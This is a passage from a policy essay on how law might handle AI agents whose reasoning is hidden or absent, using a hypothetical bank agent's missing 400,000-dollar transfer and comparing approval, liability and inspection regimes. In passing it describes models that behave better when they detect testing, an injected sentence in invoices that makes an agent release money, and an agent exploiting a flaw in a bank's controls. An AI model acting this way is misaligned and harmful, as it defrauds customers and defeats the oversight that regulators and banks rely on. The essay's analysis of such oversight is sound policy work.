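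Prior approval is less useful for controlling how a bank uses a model afterwards. A model might deserve approval as an assistant that drafts letters and still be a poor choice for moving money. Financial regulators would have to write the rules for how banks use approved models. The MONITOR Act is also a long way from becoming law. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, the bill will lapse and Schiff would have to reintroduce it.

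### Judging systems by their results

The philosopher Alex John London made the best-known case for this approach in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). He argues that in medicine, explaining a result can matter less than producing it reliably and verifying it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still don't fully understand how lithium stabilises mood. He adds that knowledge of causes is often incomplete, and that requiring explanations could keep more accurate systems from patients.

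In medicine, too, treatments with convincing explanations have done harm. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, which often come before sudden death. The drugs did suppress them, but in 1989 a trial found that patients taking either of two such drugs died more than twice as often as patients taking a placebo. A regulator that asked only for a plausible mechanism would have kept the drugs in use.

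This is a strong argument for testing every system, including those whose reasoning can be inspected. But trials can replace inspection only under conditions that drugs usually meet and AI agents often don't.

The results of a drug trial apply to future patients because the tablet doctors prescribe contains the same substance as the tablet in the trial. AI developers replace their models every few months, so test results for one version may not apply to the next. Suppose a bank's AI agent makes 50,000 payments a day, and a regulator wants to be 95% confident that it makes fewer than one harmful transfer in a million. The regulator would need to see about three million payments without a harmful transfer, which would take about 60 days. If the developer updates the model every two months, the bank will finish testing each version just as the developer withdraws it.

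A trial also has to resemble ordinary use. Unlike medicines, some language models can detect that they are being tested and may behave better when they are. People also try to make these systems fail, which doesn't happen with medicines. A thief who discovers a sentence that makes the agent release money can put it in a thousand invoices the next morning, so a failure rate measured before the discovery is a poor guide to the losses after it.

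The bank can deal with some of this. It can require its supplier to keep one version available for a year. It can also start by having the agent propose payments while clerks still make them, which produces realistic evidence without risking money, and then raise the agent's limit in stages. London's argument applies best to systems that do one defined task on similar cases, such as reading scans. Matching an invoice to an order fits that description better than the open-ended work OpenAI's agents were doing in July.

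Medicines are also monitored after approval, because a trial of 3,000 people may miss a side effect that occurs once in 10,000. Ansari draws lessons for overseeing AI in use from this system and from the reporting of aviation incidents and suspicious bank transactions. Several American states have passed laws that partly follow this approach. American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) covers those of California, New York and Illinois, which deal with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. These laws are meant for much larger events than a stolen payment. California's, for example, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars of damage.

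At the federal level, Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would rely on independent organisations to evaluate advanced models. Hashim and colleagues note that it sets no binding safety standards. An earlier version, *The Frontier Act* (2026), included theft by a model and escape from its developer's control among the catastrophic risks. The SI Force, a White House body, has given developers of the most advanced models until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

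These auditors may well lack adequate tests. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objected that the main requirements in a blueprint for federal AI rules, including evaluations of severe risks and third-party audits, depend on methods that don't yet exist. Drug regulators have agreed for decades on what a good trial looks like. If AI regulators approve models based on results before they have comparable standards, developers will largely decide what counts as a good result.

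### Putting the risk on whoever withholds the reasoning

A customer who has lost 400,000 dollars can't find out why the agent sent the money. The bank may be able to, and the developer that supplied the model has a better chance. If the law makes them pay when they can't or won't explain the transfer, they have a reason to keep records, test the agent and choose a model they can monitor. Payment law already works roughly this way, since a bank that moves a customer's money without authority usually has to refund it, whatever went wrong.

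American proposals differ in what a victim would have to prove. The AI LEAD Act of 2025 would classify AI systems as products. According to Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), which opposes the bill, it would make developers liable when a failure to exercise reasonable care causes harm. A victim may be unable to prove that failure without access to the system's reasoning. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, seems more favorable to victims. Hashim and colleagues report that it would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. A record of the model's reasoning should matter much less under such a rule.

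Another bill from 2025 would reward openness instead. VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025) reports that the bill would shield developers from lawsuits if they disclose information about their models' training and specifications. This might persuade developers to publish more, but it could also mean that no one is liable when a customer loses money because of a well-documented model.

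Courts can also draw conclusions from a failure to keep or disclose evidence. In US federal courts, if a party fails to preserve electronic records that it should have kept, the judge may tell the jury to presume that the records were unfavourable to that party, but only if it meant to deprive its opponent of them. The EU's revised product liability rules go further by letting a court presume that a product, including software, was defective if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence after the court has ordered it to. These rules apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. They compensate people for injuries, damaged property and lost data but not for purely financial losses, so they wouldn't help with the bank transfer.

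Such a presumption is unfair to a bank that has nothing to disclose. As the theory of silence implies, a court should presume the worst only when the silent party very probably knows the answer. Lawmakers can make ignorance rarer by requiring banks to record what their agents do and write. A court could then penalise a bank for having no records, without assuming what they contained. A rule that simply makes the bank pay also avoids the unfairness, because the court need not presume that the bank is hiding anything. But it makes AI more expensive to offer, so some useful services may disappear.

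Liability is a poor remedy for very large harms, because a company can't pay more than it owns and lawsuits come after the damage is done. Several proposals would therefore put inspectors inside AI companies. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, called for a law requiring independent monitors at every AI company. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) is modeled on federal oversight of large banks and nuclear plants. It notes that the Pentagon stations staff in its contractors' factories, whereas outside researchers usually reach AI companies only after something has gone wrong. It also recommends penalties for companies that hide known risks.

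The SAFE AI Act would embed government evaluators in AI companies to test models before the companies used them, even internally. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a statement from Jacobs' office, also lists civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Hashim and colleagues note that the emergency power would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect after 18 months. The draft would also let the government require developers to maintain specified levels of human oversight. A regulator might use this to set a minimum for readable reasoning.

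On-site inspectors are the best answer to concealment, because a company finds it much harder to deny having a record when an official works in the same building. In a letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups argued that voluntary commitments reach only as far as companies allow, and asked for mandatory, independent audits. But inspectors who find problems do not always get them fixed. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's own review found that its supervisors had identified serious weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them fast enough. Inspectors at an AI company would also depend on its staff to explain what they were looking at, and many inspectors might hope to work there later.

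The politics of these proposals have changed quickly. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that Senate negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. None of the three main December bills would override stronger state laws, and all three would let the government block dangerous models.

### The missing 400,000 dollars

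Each kind of rule would give a court or regulator different powers over the bank. The table assumes that the rule is already in force.

| Rule | If the agent wrote no reasoning | If the bank is hiding the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning must stay readable | Penalise the use or supply of a model that fails the standard, without learning why the money moved | Order the bank to produce the text; by denying that it exists, the bank admits to using a forbidden model |
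| Unreadable systems may not make large payments | Treat the transfer as a breach and stop the agent from making others | Do the same, unless the bank produces the text to show that its model was readable |
| Systems must meet a standard for results | Suspend the agent if its record of errors is worse than the standard allows | Do the same, and perhaps never discover that the text exists |
| The risk falls on whoever withholds | Make the bank or the developer pay without proof of fault | Presume that the text would have harmed the bank's case, and punish the concealment |

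Judging by results is the weakest of these rules against a dishonest bank. If the hidden text showed that the agent had noticed and exploited a flaw in the bank's controls, the bank could leave the flaw in place and still stay within its permitted error rate. The rule is among the better ones for an honest bank whose agent's reasoning cannot be read, because it requires evidence that the bank can collect.

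A court has to find out whether the text ever existed before it can apply the presumption or penalize concealment. It should first order the bank and the developer to keep everything they have. ComplexDiscovery, a site for specialists in electronic evidence, notes that the records agents leave are subject to two sets of retention periods and rarely appear on the lists lawyers use to decide whose files to preserve. Either the bank or the developer may already have lost its copy while the other still has one. The order should also cover the model itself so that investigators can question it, which those at OpenAI had no chance to do with the model that mattered most.

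The developer's bill is worth checking next because it commonly includes a charge for hidden reasoning. If the bill for that night includes 6,000 words of reasoning, the agent did write out reasoning, and the court can ask both companies where the text went. The bank may have received only a summary, in which case it isn't the one withholding the text.

If the bill doesn't settle the matter, an expert could give the same version of the model 100 similar payments. If the model writes out its reasoning for 99 of them, the bank's claim that the model wrote nothing on the night of the theft would be hard to believe. If it does so for only 10, the claim is quite plausible, and the court should not presume that the bank is hiding anything. The customer shouldn't have to wait for this investigation. The bank can refund her first and then argue with the developer over who bears the loss.
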